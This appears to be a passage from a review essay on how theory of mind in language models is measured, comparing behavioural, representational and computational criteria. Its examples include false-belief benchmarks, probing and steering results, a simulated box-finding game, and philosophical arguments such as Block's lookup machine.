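In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) give two possible causes of this gap. Models may lack some of the reasoning that connects a mental state to behaviour, or they may have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it under ordinary conditions. The researchers compared reminders, worked examples and brief additional training on answered questions.

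On SimpleToM, a reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on behaviour questions from 28.9% to 63.2%, and adding the training brought it to 69.7%. Worked examples raised accuracy on behaviour questions to 66.0% but lowered it on judgement questions from 26.2% to 14.0%. The examples may have taught the model something about one kind of question, since helping it use a general understanding it already had of what characters know should have raised both scores. Saxena and colleagues accept that recovered accuracy doesn't prove the model already had the knowledge, and that a model may be capable even if it still makes errors.

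Their baseline also shows how much the scoring method may matter. They chose the answer with the highest likelihood under the model, while Gu and colleagues had models generate their answers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness and 26.2% on judgement in the newer study, compared with 88.1% and 54.6% in the older one. The prompts may also differ, so the scoring method may not explain the whole difference.

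A correct answer about awareness is thus one of several performances that depend on knowing what Mary knows. Someone who tested GPT-4o with only the first question would conclude that it understands her almost perfectly, and with only the third, the opposite. Neither question directly measures an underlying competence, and neither do the children's looks, mat movements or spoken answers. But the children in Clements and Perner's study anticipated what Sam would do before they could say it, while these models can say what Mary knows but often mispredict what she will do.

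### From answers to actions

When a model is asked to predict behaviour, it is still answering a question. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) instead had models act in a simulated room. One agent, Marie, knows which of two boxes contains money, and another, the participant, must find it. Over ten rounds, the agents move, turn and show facial expressions. Every third round, the participant also asks Marie a question. Marie should help the participant in cooperative trials and hinder them in competitive ones.

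The prompt also assigns Marie a level of theory of mind. At level 0, she follows her own preferences without considering what the participant will infer from them. At level 1, she tries to influence what the participant believes. The participant should therefore end up at the right box in every condition except the competitive one at level 1, where Marie should mislead him.

The researchers evaluated 13 models, 11 of them vision-language models, which process both images and text. (The paper's conclusion gives the total as 16.) Each model played 200 trials, 50 per condition. The vision-language models did not reliably produce the expected outcomes, and changing Marie's level had no reliable effect on what they did. With three of them, the agents often failed to reach either box. Several others tended to choose the same box regardless of where the money was.

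Among models whose agents did move, sending a signal was a separate problem from using it. With the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3.5, Marie moved and looked clearly towards the money in cooperative trials, but the participant's choices were unrelated to these signals. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, Marie's movements pointed towards the money in both competitive conditions (0.82 and 0.72 on a scale from −1 to 1), even though she was supposed to lead the participant away in one of them.

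Only PCM-LLM, a hybrid system with a purpose-built theory-of-mind module, did well in all conditions. Yan and colleagues take this to suggest that an explicit link between beliefs and actions is enough for such tasks. But PCM-LLM's Marie also moved towards the money almost every time, even when she should have been deceiving. The participant tended to go against her movements in that condition, but this may have been due to distrust or misleading answers more than misleading movements.

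The experiment can't establish that the models had the beliefs, though the study's title suggests that they did and failed to act on them. The prompt supplied a structured list of preferences, emotions and positions, and the researchers never scored a separate question about what the participant believed. A model could fail because it misunderstood that belief, misread the coordinates or chose a bad movement. For the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5, removing the images made Marie's signals clearer in cooperative trials, so vision was part of the problem there. No people played the game for comparison, and none of the vision-language models tested had more than 15 billion parameters.

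To compare a model's answers with its actions, an experimenter could stop the game before each of Marie's moves and ask the model which box the participant thinks holds the money. Asking in a copy of the run would keep the question from influencing the move. The experimenter would look for trials in which the model answers correctly but makes a move that would help only if the participant believed something else.

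## How behavioural and representational criteria count the mismatches

People can accept every measurement of Mistral and still disagree about whether it understands beliefs, because some judge understanding by the model's answers and others by what probes find in its internal representations. Mistral answered only 33% of BigToM's false-belief questions correctly, but the best probe correctly identified the character's belief in about 76% of false-belief stories. More data on Mistral might not settle the disagreement.

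*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) traces much of the dispute about theory of mind in language models to a similar disagreement. Some researchers want to know whether a model attributes the same mental states as people do, and others want to know whether it does so by the same computation. In the paper's notation, a person observes actions A and attributes a mental state M = f(A), while the model produces M′ = f′(A), so the first question is whether M′ equals M and the second is whether f′ equals f. Claims that models have theory of mind and denials that they do can both be right, because most claims rely on matching answers and most denials rely on altered stories that suggest a different computation.

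### Five criteria

The mismatches between tracking and answers require a finer division, because a model can contain a belief without using it.

| Criterion | What it requires of a model |
|---|---|
| Success on a test | Correct answers to a fixed set of belief questions, up to a level that the researchers set in advance |
| Stable disposition | Correct answers when the wording, story and type of question change, including where a shortcut would fail |
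| Decodable belief | Activations from which a probe recovers the belief in new stories, more accurately than it could from the facts alone |
| Used belief | Information about the belief that affects the answer, so that changing it moves the answer margin as a change of belief should |
| Human computation | The same steps from story to answer as people take |

Success on a test is the easiest criterion to apply. It works for any system, including models whose activations outsiders can't inspect, and psychologists use it with children. It also prevents researchers from explaining away results they don't like. But a system can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to detect. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror test, which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead passes if it looks at its reflection and touches its own forehead. A robot programmed to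 touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass without recognising itself.

That robot would fail as soon as it saw a red dot on someone else's forehead, so a stable disposition is harder to fake. The main argument for this criterion is that we judge other people by it. If a friend reliably predicts what mistaken people will do, in real life and in novels, we conclude that she understands beliefs without examining her brain.

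But varied tests also measure other abilities. In one altered story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate" but made of transparent plastic, and models that had passed the ordinary version still predicted that Sam would believe the label. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may fail this story because it doesn't connect transparency with being able to see inside. They also cite an experiment in which people also did worse on altered stories, though still much better than the models.

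By the representational criterion, a model tracks a belief if a probe can decode that belief from its internal states, whatever the model answers. This is useful when the answer format hides what the model has worked out, as when Mistral picked the wrong letter but wrote the right belief beside it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give an analogy for the main objection. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument can reconstruct the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word, let alone understand it. Similarly, a text file of Noor's story would satisfy the criterion if the probe were powerful enough, because the words determine what she believes. The criterion is therefore informative only if the probe's power is limited and there is a control for what the probe can infer by itself.

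The ripples don't affect any verbal output from the pond, so they don't meet the requirement that a belief be used. A belief that the model uses also explains its answer, which a belief that can merely be decoded may not. However, the criterion is hard to apply. If the model has two copies of a representation, removing one may change nothing, and an intervention may change the answer by altering the representation of the old state rather than of what Noor believes.

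Hu and colleagues favour studying computations. Nobody can test every behaviour that an understanding of beliefs makes possible, just as nobody can test every multiplication. Knowing the algorithm would allow predictions about the untested cases. But requiring a model to use the *human* algorithm goes further. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption behind this requirement "mechanistic chauvinism". A network that learned a general method of addition could be competent at adding even if people add differently.

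Researchers also have not agreed on which human algorithm to compare models with. People may apply a theory of how minds produce actions, simulate the other person's decision, or read mental states more directly from visible features. Hu and colleagues add that it is unclear what "the same" would mean when comparing activity in a network with a symbolic description.

### Block's machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a famous extreme case of success without the capacity. It concerns a machine built for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time. Block imagined programmers who list every possible one-hour conversation in which the machine's side sounds sensible. Whenever the judge types something, the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with everything typed so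 far and prints the next line.

Block's hypothetical machine would answer any belief question that fits into an hour's conversation, including questions about altered versions of the Sally-Anne story, but it only looks up lines that its programmers chose. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it.

Nobody could build the full machine, because if the judge had 1,000 possible remarks at each of 20 turns, the list would need 10^60 conversations, billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. But BigToM is a fixed test, so a table with 5,000 rows would get a perfect score on it and would also satisfy the rule that a model must pass both versions of a story. Language models can't store every possible story either, but they can memorise well-known ones.

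One reply is that internal differences don't matter if they don't affect actual or potential behaviour. On this view, someone who had talked to the machine for years and then learned how it worked should still call it intelligent. Another reply is that the machine does fail behaviourally, because it has no responses left after the hour is up. This second reply seems weak, because a longer list would postpone that failure without changing what the machine does at each turn.

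The requirement that the belief be used excludes the machine more clearly. Its programmers could change the line that predicts Noor will pour the oat milk without changing the line that reports what she believes. In a system that represents her belief, changing that representation should alter both answers. An experimenter can test a language model for this by changing the belief information once and then asking several kinds of question. When Zhu and colleagues did something similar by steering Mistral, the same direction helped with actions but not much with backward beliefs.

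### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky applied the distinction between competence and performance to language in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). A speaker who loses track of a verb's subject in a long sentence still knows the grammar and can usually correct the mistake on a second reading. Linguists in this tradition treat most such errors as irrelevant to competence, though Millière and Buckner note that many cognitive scientists doubt that competence and performance can be separated so cleanly.

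Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should distinguish competence from performance. Andrew Lampinen's study of nested sentences shows why. Researchers had found that people beat language models at matching distant subjects and verbs, but they had given only the people instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

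Roni Katzir (2023) takes the opposite view of language models, writing that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". Hu and Levy interpret this to mean that a model's weights and the preceding text determine its next-word probabilities, which the model computes every time. More time doesn't help a model, though it may help a person recover from an error.

The first part of this argument doesn't rule out a performance error. A pocket calculator with a broken display shows the wrong digits every time, even though its adding circuit works. The part about time is true of one pass through an ordinary transformer, which has a fixed number of layers, but not of every model. Millière and Rathkopf describe Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat some of its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and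 needed larger jars because "the ___ were too big". It ranked "jars" above "glow sticks" with few repetitions and reversed that order with more, although the prompt and the weights stayed the same.

Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities that a model assigns to text as its competence, and its replies to prompts as its performance. This works well for their grammatical examples, where a researcher can compare "is" with "are" directly. For beliefs, the proposal leaves open which probabilities to compare. Qwen3-0.6B gave YES a higher probability than NO on all 1,200 logic problems, which would suggest it had no competence, but the size of the gap separated valid from invalid conclusions quite well. OLMo 2 13B's probabilities followed a character's knowledge more closely after "goes to get" than after "thinks", and it is hard to see why only one of these wordings should count as measuring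 competence.

Millière and Rathkopf define competence without reference to any particular measurement, as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions. They describe three kinds of factor that can prevent a competent model from succeeding:

- An auxiliary task demand is something that the test requires in addition to the capacity, such as commenting on a sentence's grammar instead of just following it.
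- A computational bottleneck limits how much processing the model can do before it answers, as in the glow-stick example.
- Mechanistic interference occurs when another process inside the model disrupts the one that would solve the problem.

Small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, provide a clear example of the third. A network can form a general method for the task while answers it memorised earlier still reduce its accuracy on new problems. That accuracy improves once training removes the memorised answers.

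Millière and Rathkopf object that researchers often use the distinction to discount a model's successes but rarely apply it to failures. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes the related point that an isolated failure is seldom enough to rule out a capacity for which there is otherwise good evidence. But Mistral's failures were hardly isolated, since it failed on two thirds of the false-belief questions.

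### Four cases

The table applies each criterion to four cases and gives the answer to one question: does the model count as tracking the belief?

| Criterion | Mistral's false-belief errors | A verdict lost to an offset | A nested-belief retrieval error | An answer driven by "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a test | No | No | No | Yes on false beliefs, no if both versions count |
| Stable disposition | No | No, unless the prompt may include examples | Not at that depth | No |
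| Decodable belief | Yes, on average | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Used belief | Partly | Probably, in the margin | No | Very little |
| Human computation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The second case is Qwen3-0.6B on the logic problems, where "belief" means the verdict on whether a conclusion follows. The third covers the errors by Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B that matched the answer to a shallower question. The fourth is OLMo 2 13B, which answered 94% of false-belief stories correctly after the word "thinks".

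Mistral meets the representational criterion, because the character's belief can be decoded, but it fails the behavioural one, because it fails the test. Requiring that the model also use the decoded belief gives an intermediate result. Mistral named the real state less often when the character had missed the change, so something about what the character saw affected its answers. It is unknown whether this had any effect in the stories Mistral got wrong. Steering doesn't settle the question, because it may only have pushed the model towards the old state.

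How the offset case is counted depends on what "affects the answer" means. Qwen3-0.6B's margin on the logic problems varied with the verdict, but its choice never did. Similarly, a parcel scale can weigh correctly even if its alarm is useless because someone set the limit so low that every parcel triggers it. The model probably used the verdict if use means any influence on the margin, but it did not if use means an influence on the choice. Influence on the margin is only probable because the evidence is a correlation between verdicts and margins, and Villuri and colleagues did not intervene on the activations that carry the verdict.

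In the nested case, the models did attribute beliefs, but not the one they were asked about. You et al. report that in most second-order errors, the model gives the innermost person's own belief. Suppose the manager wrongly thinks that Noor saw the swap. The manager then thinks that Noor believes the pitcher contains almond milk, and a model that answers "oat milk" has given Noor's own belief. To give that answer, the model must separate her belief from the facts at least to some extent.

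Models have less trouble with simpler nested questions. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, instruction-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters or more passed second-order questions about an object's colour that could not be answered by copying or by choosing the latest colour mentioned. On a version with moved objects, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 97%, while models with 1 and 3 billion parameters stayed near chance. Any claim about whether a model understands nested beliefs should therefore specify the depth of nesting and the type of story.

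In the "thinks" case, the model answers correctly with little or no tracking of belief. OLMo 2 13B passes a test made up only of false-belief stories, but mostly because it names the old location whether or not the character saw the move. Trott and colleagues mention a proposal from linguistics that "John thinks A" weakly implies that A is false. Following that hint may be good use of language, but the hint is the same in both versions of the story, so it can't be a way of tracking what the character believes. Larger models in their study also tended to show the effect of "thinks" more strongly, so scale alone is unlikely to remove it.

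The human-computation row is effectively blank, and the "thinks" case adds a further problem. People also lean towards the old location after "thinks", so the model's bias would count in its favour if the criterion were matching people.

### When a wrong answer is only a performance error

Claims about performance limits need independent support, or they can be used to protect a theory from bad results. Millière and Buckner make this point about people too. For example, if a model answered every belief question at random, someone could claim that it understands beliefs perfectly but that an unknown process replaces half of its answers with wrong ones. If that defence were acceptable, no failure could count against a capacity.

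Anyone who attributes wrong answers to performance error should therefore identify an interfering factor using evidence other than those answers. The factor must also lie outside the capacity under test. Millière and Rathkopf draw this line by cause, calling a failure auxiliary if its cause lies in parts of the system that don't explain its successes. Finally, removing the factor should lead the model to answer correctly without giving it the answers.

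The last condition is easy to break without noticing. Reminding the model that Noor didn't see the swap does part of the inference for it, and pushing it towards the old state does all of it. A good safeguard is to apply the same change to both the false-belief and true-belief versions of each story. The right answer differs between them, so a change that corrects the model's answer to the false-belief version and leaves its answer to the true-belief version correct can't simply have supplied one answer.

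The offset in Qwen3-0.6B meets these conditions best. Researchers can measure it from the margins without knowing which conclusions are valid, and moving the cut-off to the median margin raised accuracy to 81%. A single number used for all 1,200 problems can't contain their answers. The other 19% of answers remain unexplained, and some may be ordinary failures of competence.

Even this case can be disputed, because setting the cut-off is arguably part of judging. A person who declares every argument valid is a poor judge of arguments, even if her confidence closely tracks their quality. So the offset excuses the model if the capacity in question is telling valid from invalid conclusions, but not if it is deciding which ones to accept.

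The 13 Mistral replies in which only the letter was wrong are good candidates for performance errors, because choosing letters has nothing to do with understanding beliefs. The remaining errors may come from a preference for the real state of the world, but nobody has measured that preference in Mistral's margins. Steering improved the false-belief answers but made the true-belief answers worse, so it doesn't fully pass the safeguard.

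It is also debatable whether that preference is external to the capacity. Having to avoid answering with the real location may be an extra demand of the test, as some psychologists hold for children, but separating what someone believes from what is true is what a false-belief test measures. The preference looks like an external factor if it is constant and leaves the ranking intact, and more like incomplete understanding if it overrides what the character saw in some stories but not in others.

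The nested error fails the test on present evidence. The models selected the part of the story that answers a shallower question, and selecting the right part is much of the work of answering a nested question. The same kind of selection produced their correct answers. HopTrace improved the results, but it did so by passing the chain of perspectives to an ordinary program.

A defender could instead appeal to a computational bottleneck, since transformers can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. That hypothesis is reasonable, and it would be fairer to test it by letting the model write out each perspective in its own words, with no outside program. Another response is to assess the model together with its tools. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a capacity missing from a bare model may appear in a larger system with external tools or memory. Gemma with the HopTrace program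 can answer many nested questions that Gemma alone can't, much as a person can remember more with a notebook.

### When a shortcut disqualifies a right answer

Sceptics can likewise protect their view by attributing every success to some unknown shortcut. This explanation should carry the same burden of proof as an appeal to performance errors. A sceptic should name the cue, show that the model follows it when the cue and the belief lead to different answers, and check that the story used to test this isn't harder for an unrelated reason.

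Hu and colleagues describe a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. An experimenter can check this by starting the fork in the bedroom and having Sally move it to the kitchen. If the model still answers "kitchen", it was relying on where forks usually are. This version adds no transparent bags or extra characters, so a wrong answer is hard to explain by difficulty.

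Retraining creates another kind of shortcut. If a company updates its model on the stories that exposed a weakness, the model can then pass them without any change in how it handles beliefs. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and compare it to adding a row to a multiplication table after each wrong answer. They recommend testing openly available models that don't change. New stories help less than expected, because they can end up in training too.

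But a model that uses a shortcut may still be able to track beliefs. Most adults know from memory that seven times eight is fifty-six and can also work out 47 × 83, but their memorised answer is no evidence of whether they can do the longer multiplication. Similarly, OLMo 2 13B's answers after "thinks" are poor evidence that it tracks beliefs, yet its answers after "goes to get" clearly depended on something about what the character knew.

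Some shortcuts also come close to the capacity to track beliefs. The rule "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the right answer in every standard Sally-Anne story, and people probably use it. It fails if someone phones Sally and falsely tells her that the ball is in the cupboard. A shortcut counts more against a model the fewer kinds of story it works for, so a rule based on the word "thinks", which fails within the standard stories, counts more than the rule about last seeing an object, which fails only outside them.

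### Degrees of credit

This may suggest that a yes-or-no verdict is the wrong goal. Van Duijn and colleagues usefully distinguish two senses in which a language model might contain a model of the world. In the weak sense, a probe need only be able to decode the state of the world from the activations. In the strong sense, the information must also be coherent, affect what the model does and carry over to new situations.

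They illustrate this with the board game Othello. A network trained on randomly generated games passed tests of coherence, while one trained on championship games did not, probably because good players reach only a small fraction of the possible positions. Models might handle beliefs unevenly for a similar reason. Stories about moved objects are common, but stories in which someone hears a false rumour that the object is in a third place are probably less so.

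On this scale, Mistral has belief information in the weak sense. Llama-3-70B comes closer to the strong sense for the stories about Bob and Carla, where swapping activations changed the model's answers as the proposed mechanism predicted. However, nobody in those stories has a false belief.

Graded credit also suits children, who don't acquire every part of belief understanding at once. The objection is that the same grade can hide different problems. Mistral averages 64% over true and false beliefs. A model that scored 64% on each would be worse at telling the two conditions apart (a sensitivity, d′, of about 0.7 against Mistral's 1.2), but it would have no preference for the real state. That model would need better information about the character, whereas Mistral needs a better cut-off.

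A graded measure of understanding also needs a minimum standard. If decodability alone counted as partial understanding, the text file of Noor's story would qualify, since her belief can be decoded from the text too. It seems more accurate to credit a model with *information* about a belief when a probe can read it, and with understanding only when that information affects several kinds of answer. Separate results for each criterion would then be more informative than a total.

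How much each result matters depends on why someone is asking. Hu and colleagues accept that a model used by the public may have to meet the strictest test, however complex the situation, because its mistakes could cause emotional or physical harm. If Noor's customer is allergic to almonds and a model has to warn her, the model's internal belief is no help if it doesn't affect its answer. But an engineer who wants to repair the model needs to know whether the belief was missing, went unused or fell on the wrong side of a cut-off, because each fault needs a different repair.
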